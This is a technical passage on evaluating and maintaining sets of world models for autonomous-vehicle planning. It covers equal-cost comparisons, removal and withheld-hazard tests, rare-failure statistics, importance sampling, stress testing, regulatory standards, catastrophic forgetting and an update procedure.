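### Comparing the set with one model at equal cost

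A fair test compares a set of models with the best single model that can be built and run with the same total resources. If the set uses half a second of computing per decision, the single model should also get half a second, which it can use to check more plans or look further ahead. It should also get as much training data and engineering time as the set. Better data alone greatly improved the Wisconsin driving model, so beating a single model that received less data or work is weak evidence for using a set.

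Prediction error alone is not enough to compare the models. Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety describes a 2020 experiment in which Lambert and colleagues altered the last layer of a model used to balance a pole on a cart. The altered model fitted held-out data as well as before but controlled the cart much worse.

Both systems therefore have to drive, and the engineers have to count harm and completed trips together, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely crash but will also rarely finish a trip.

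Running both systems from the same starting situations can make a difference between them easier to detect. Suppose the single model causes harm in 60 of 2,000 simulated trips and the set of models in 40. If the two were tested from different starting situations, the difference is only just significant (p = 0.04). If they were tested from the same 2,000 situations and 30 of these led to harm under both, then 30 led to harm only under the single model and ten only under the set. The p-value is then 0.002.

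### Removing one model at a time

A removal test shows which models are responsible for the set's results. The engineers remove one model, reset the weights and the alarm threshold for the rest, and repeat the same trips. The invented results below are for a set of S, D and a video model V, which predicts pedestrians well.

| System | Harm in 400 icy trips | Harm in 400 trips with pedestrians | Ordinary trips completed on time, of 1,000 |
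|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 4 | 12 | 940 |
| Without S | 4 | 12 | 870 |
| Without D | 21 | 12 | 950 |
| Without V | 4 | 38 | 945 |
| V alone, with all the computing | 20 | 10 | 960 |

D prevents harm on ice and V prevents harm to pedestrians. S prevents none, but it is so fast that the planner can evaluate many more plans, and more trips finish on time.

Compared with V alone, the full set avoids 16 harms in 400 icy trips and makes 20 more ordinary trips late. (The difference of two pedestrian harms could easily be due to chance.) If one trip in 1,000 is icy, a million trips include 1,000 icy ones, so the set prevents about 40 skids and causes about 20,000 delays. The full set is worth using if a skid is more than 500 times as bad as a late trip.

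Testing the system by removing one model at a time can mislead engineers if two models cover the same hazard. Removing either one changes nothing, so the engineers might conclude that they can drop both. Before dropping several models, they should test the system with all of those models removed at once.

Wang and colleagues recommend a further test that helps to locate a failure. From one starting situation, the engineers score a fixed list of plans in the world model and again in an independent simulator or on a test track. If $\hat\tau$ is the plan the world model selects and $\tau^*$ the best feasible plan under the reference, the loss from relying on the world model is

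$$U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau),$$

where $U_{\text{ref}}$ is a plan's score in the reference. A zero means that the selection was as good as the list allowed, even if every plan on the list was dangerous. The engineers therefore also have to check how often the list includes a known safe plan. Wang and colleagues present this protocol as a recommendation, not an established method.

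### Withholding a hazard from training

A withheld-hazard test simulates a hazard that nobody anticipated, because tests on known hazards do not show how the system would cope with one. The engineers choose one type of hazard, such as ice, remove every example of it from the training and calibration data, and retrain the learned models. They then run the system on ice and record whether any model predicts the harm, whether the alarm goes off, and whether the car avoids the skid.

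They should run the test both with and without D. The test with D shows whether a hand-written rule protects the car when the learned models have a gap. Without D, nothing in the system represents ice, so the result depends on the alarm and the fallback. Cao and Bansal's slippery zone was a test of the second kind, and UNISafe's disagreement alarm failed it.

If the engineers repeat the exercise for 20 types of hazard and the system handles 14 of them, the success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. Even that range may overstate how well the system would handle real surprises, because engineers can withhold only hazards they know about.

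The test is also hard to run on a model built from a general video model, as Waymo's simulator is. The video model's training videos probably contained ice, and the engineers cannot remove it afterwards. They can instead test with conditions that no video shows, such as a simulated road whose friction changes in an unnatural pattern, but these resemble real hazards less closely.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

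Suppose each trial has the same chance $p$ of harm and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The firm therefore needs about three million trips without harm to show that harm occurs less than once in a million trips. At 1,000 trips a day, that takes more than eight years. A single harmful trip raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. An update to the models can make the earlier trips irrelevant, unless the engineers can show that the update did not change how the car behaves in danger.

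The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. In the firm's record, one crossing in 1,000 was fast and below freezing. Three million crossings with that mix would include about 3,000 such crossings, enough to bound the skid rate on them at about 1 in 1,000. If the firm then opened a route where such crossings were ten times as common, the same evidence would support an overall bound of only about 1 in 100,000 there.

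Testing the hazard directly is much quicker. On a cold test track, 3,000 fast crossings would give the same bound for ice as three million ordinary ones, though they would not test for other dangers.

### Importance sampling

Simulation can also concentrate on dangerous conditions. In importance sampling, the program draws those conditions more often than they really occur, then gives each run a weight that corrects for this. If $f(x)$ is the real probability of conditions $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability with which the program draws them, the estimated rate of harm is

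$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in harm and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an engineer uses D to estimate the fraction of crossings that end in a skid on ice. The true fraction under D is $0.001 \times 0.05$, or 1 in 20,000. Ordinary simulation needs about two million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of its value. If half the runs use fast, freezing crossings, each of those runs has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and about 3,900 runs give the same precision.

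The method is unreliable if the program rarely draws a dangerous condition that the engineer has overlooked. Suppose a second hazard occurs in 1 of 10,000 crossings and causes harm half the time, which makes it as large a risk as ice. If the program draws it only once in 100,000 runs, there is a 96% chance that none of the 3,900 runs includes it. The estimate is then half the true rate, and its calculated error is misleadingly small. If one run does include the hazard and ends in harm, that run has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 26 times the true rate. Drawing half the runs from the real distribution keeps every weight at or below 2, but the estimate still misses the hazard if no run includes it.

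### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of estimating their rate. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A search program controls the disturbances around the system, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. It looks for the most probable sequence that ends in harm:

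$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in harm.}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the simulated state. The program learns from each run which disturbances bring the system closer to failure, often by reinforcement learning.

Three 1-in-1,000 gusts in a row have a probability of one in a billion. A 1-in-100 sensor delay followed by a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pedestrian stepping out is 10,000 times more likely. If both sequences cause a crash, the search favours the second, which is more useful to the engineers. The search can find such a case in far fewer runs than random simulation, but it does not estimate the overall rate of harm, and failing to find a crash does not prove that none exists.

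Neither method can find a hazard that the simulator lacks. Suppose the engineer runs 2,000 fast, freezing crossings in S. Because S does not model ice, there is a 98% chance that none ends in a skid. More runs or a better search will not help, because S has no state for the road surface.

A mixed set of models is useful for testing even if the car never plans with all of them. The engineers can search for failures in each model separately and replay every failure in the others. If a skid appears in D but not in S, a test on a real road can show which model is right. It also makes sense to reserve one good simulator for testing, since the planner will have found plans that exploit the errors of the models it uses. Wang and colleagues warn that even a detailed simulator may share omissions with the system under test.

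### What the standards ask for

A world model can omit a hazard even when every component works as designed, so the omission is not a fault in the usual engineering sense. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from inadequate specification or performance, which would include a planner whose model ignores ice. The standard has a section on the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and a further clause on the period after release. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a manufacturer has to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones.

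The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953, can put a number on the unknown part. If $n$ trips have revealed $N_1$ kinds of hazard exactly once each, the chance that the next trip reveals a new kind is about $N_1/n$. Twelve such kinds in 100,000 trips would give a chance of about 1 in 8,300. The estimate counts only hazards that somebody recognises, so a danger missing from the logs will not affect it.

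For machine learning, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) deals with unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system is safe, but ISO notes that it does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

The European rules are more explicit about the limits of models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. If a manufacturer uses simulation as evidence, the 2022 text requires it to:

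- justify its modelling assumptions and show how they limit the simulation;
- identify the sources of uncertainty;
- list the scenarios it used to validate the simulation, with the limits of their parameters;
- store every version that produced data for certification.

The assessment then defines the conditions under which the simulation counts as evidence. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. These requirements apply to simulations used for approval, but a similar record for each model in the car would be just as useful. The record for S would state that the model is valid only above freezing.

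A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual tests are credible, and monitor performance after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to a record of the forum's March session on the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules relied more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing tools, quotes provisions requiring that simulation, track and road tests together cover foreseeable conditions.

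A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, is based on safety cases. UL Standards & Engagement added autonomous trucks to its scope in the third edition, published in 2023. UL states that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and requires no particular technology, so a manufacturer could argue for one model or for several. The equal-cost and withheld-hazard tests would be natural evidence for either argument.

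### What an update can erase

A neural network that learns from new data can lose what it learned from old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) measured which part of an agent forgets. The agent, a small version of DreamerV3 with a learned world model and a separate policy, learned a series of grid puzzles. Nijjer repeated each experiment three times.

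In Nijjer's experiments, when the agent learned a second task without access to old data, its score on the first fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27. Nijjer then let it keep and replay all its past experience while learning four tasks. The world model could still distinguish success from failure on old tasks, but the policy's score on one of them fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6.

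Nijjer had the policy relearn the task from the world model alone, by practising in imagined rollouts and imitating the best quarter of them, and it recovered in all three runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same frozen world model failed in all three. When the agent also practised old tasks by imitating its best imagined rollouts throughout training, it passed all four tasks in every run and took about 15% more computing. An agent that imitated successful recordings instead also passed, but averaged 0.68 on the hardest task, compared with 0.82.

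In one puzzle, touching lava ended the episode, and at first the agent passed the puzzle in only 19–42% of later checks. The program had been counting imagined rewards after the imagined episode was over, and correcting this raised the figure to 67–100%. In another test, Nijjer froze the policy while the world model went on learning, and the score on the old task fell almost to zero because the latent states the policy received no longer meant the same thing. A fallback policy or alarm that reads a latent state could fail for the same reason after a world model update, so engineers have to retest both.

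These were small puzzles, and each old task had supplied plenty of data. A rare hazard is harder to preserve. If 100 of 10 million stored steps involve ice, a random training batch of 1,000 steps has about a 1% chance of containing any. Reserving ten places in every batch for icy steps solves that problem, but the engineers must choose from all the icy steps, whether or not the vehicle skidded. If they kept only the skids, the model would learn that every icy crossing ends in one.

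Some models are designed to avoid forgetting. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) use a shallow model that learns continuously from all its experience. They prove a bound on its regret, the extra error it accumulates compared with the best fixed model. It also did better than deep world models with several standard protections against forgetting. But a model trained on all its experience can still fit a rare case badly if that case contributes little to its total error.

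D has a simpler protection, because its ice rule is written down and a summer of new data cannot erase it. This is a good reason to keep at least one model that does not learn from the fleet's records.

### A maintenance procedure

1. **Log each alarm with every model's prediction.** The log should also record the action, the outcome and the version of each model. If the car slowed down and did not skid, this does not show that D was wrong, because S and D agree about slow crossings. The engineers need another measurement, such as wheel slip or a friction test by a vehicle without passengers, before they record which model was right. Wang and colleagues add that the log must mark when a fallback intervened, or the next model may learn that the situation was ordinary.

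2. **Store rare cases permanently.** Part of the collection goes into every training run, and the rest stays out of training so that engineers can test with it. A routine that deletes unusual data as errors should not have access to either part.

3. **Check whether an update is necessary.** *Before We Adapt* (2026) argues that an agent should reuse existing knowledge directly if it still applies. When driving in a new city produces large errors, the cause may be a badly mounted camera, and retraining would teach the model to expect it.

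4. **Update one model at a time.** If all the learned models train on the same new data, they may become more alike, so the engineers should count their joint misses again. They also need to carry the change through to the rest of the system. Zou points out that planners, simulators, monitors and safety cases can each contain a different version of the operating limits. If new tests show ice at 2°C, for example, changing D is not enough when the monitor still assumes that ice needs 0°C.

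5. **Compare the old and new versions on stored cases.** The team should set the acceptance limits before seeing the results and report each hazard separately. If a new model catches two icy cases that the old one missed but loses eight that it caught, the engineers should find out why before releasing it, even if its average error has improved. They also have to recalibrate the alarm.

6. **Release the update gradually.** The new version first runs in shadow mode, making predictions that do not control the car. A few cars then use it, and the old version stays ready. Wang and colleagues recommend counting a rollback as successful only if it restores the whole previous combination of models, planner and thresholds, passes a test, and finishes within a set time.

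7. **Retire a model only when another represents its hazards.** A low weight or a long period without accidents is not enough. To replace D, a new model has to pass the admission procedure for icy conditions, including its checks on timing and shared sensors, and catch every one of at least 59 independent icy cases. After that, D can run in shadow mode for a winter. If it gives a warning that the remaining models miss, it goes back into the set. If it does not, the engineers can remove it from the car and keep a working copy with its test cases.
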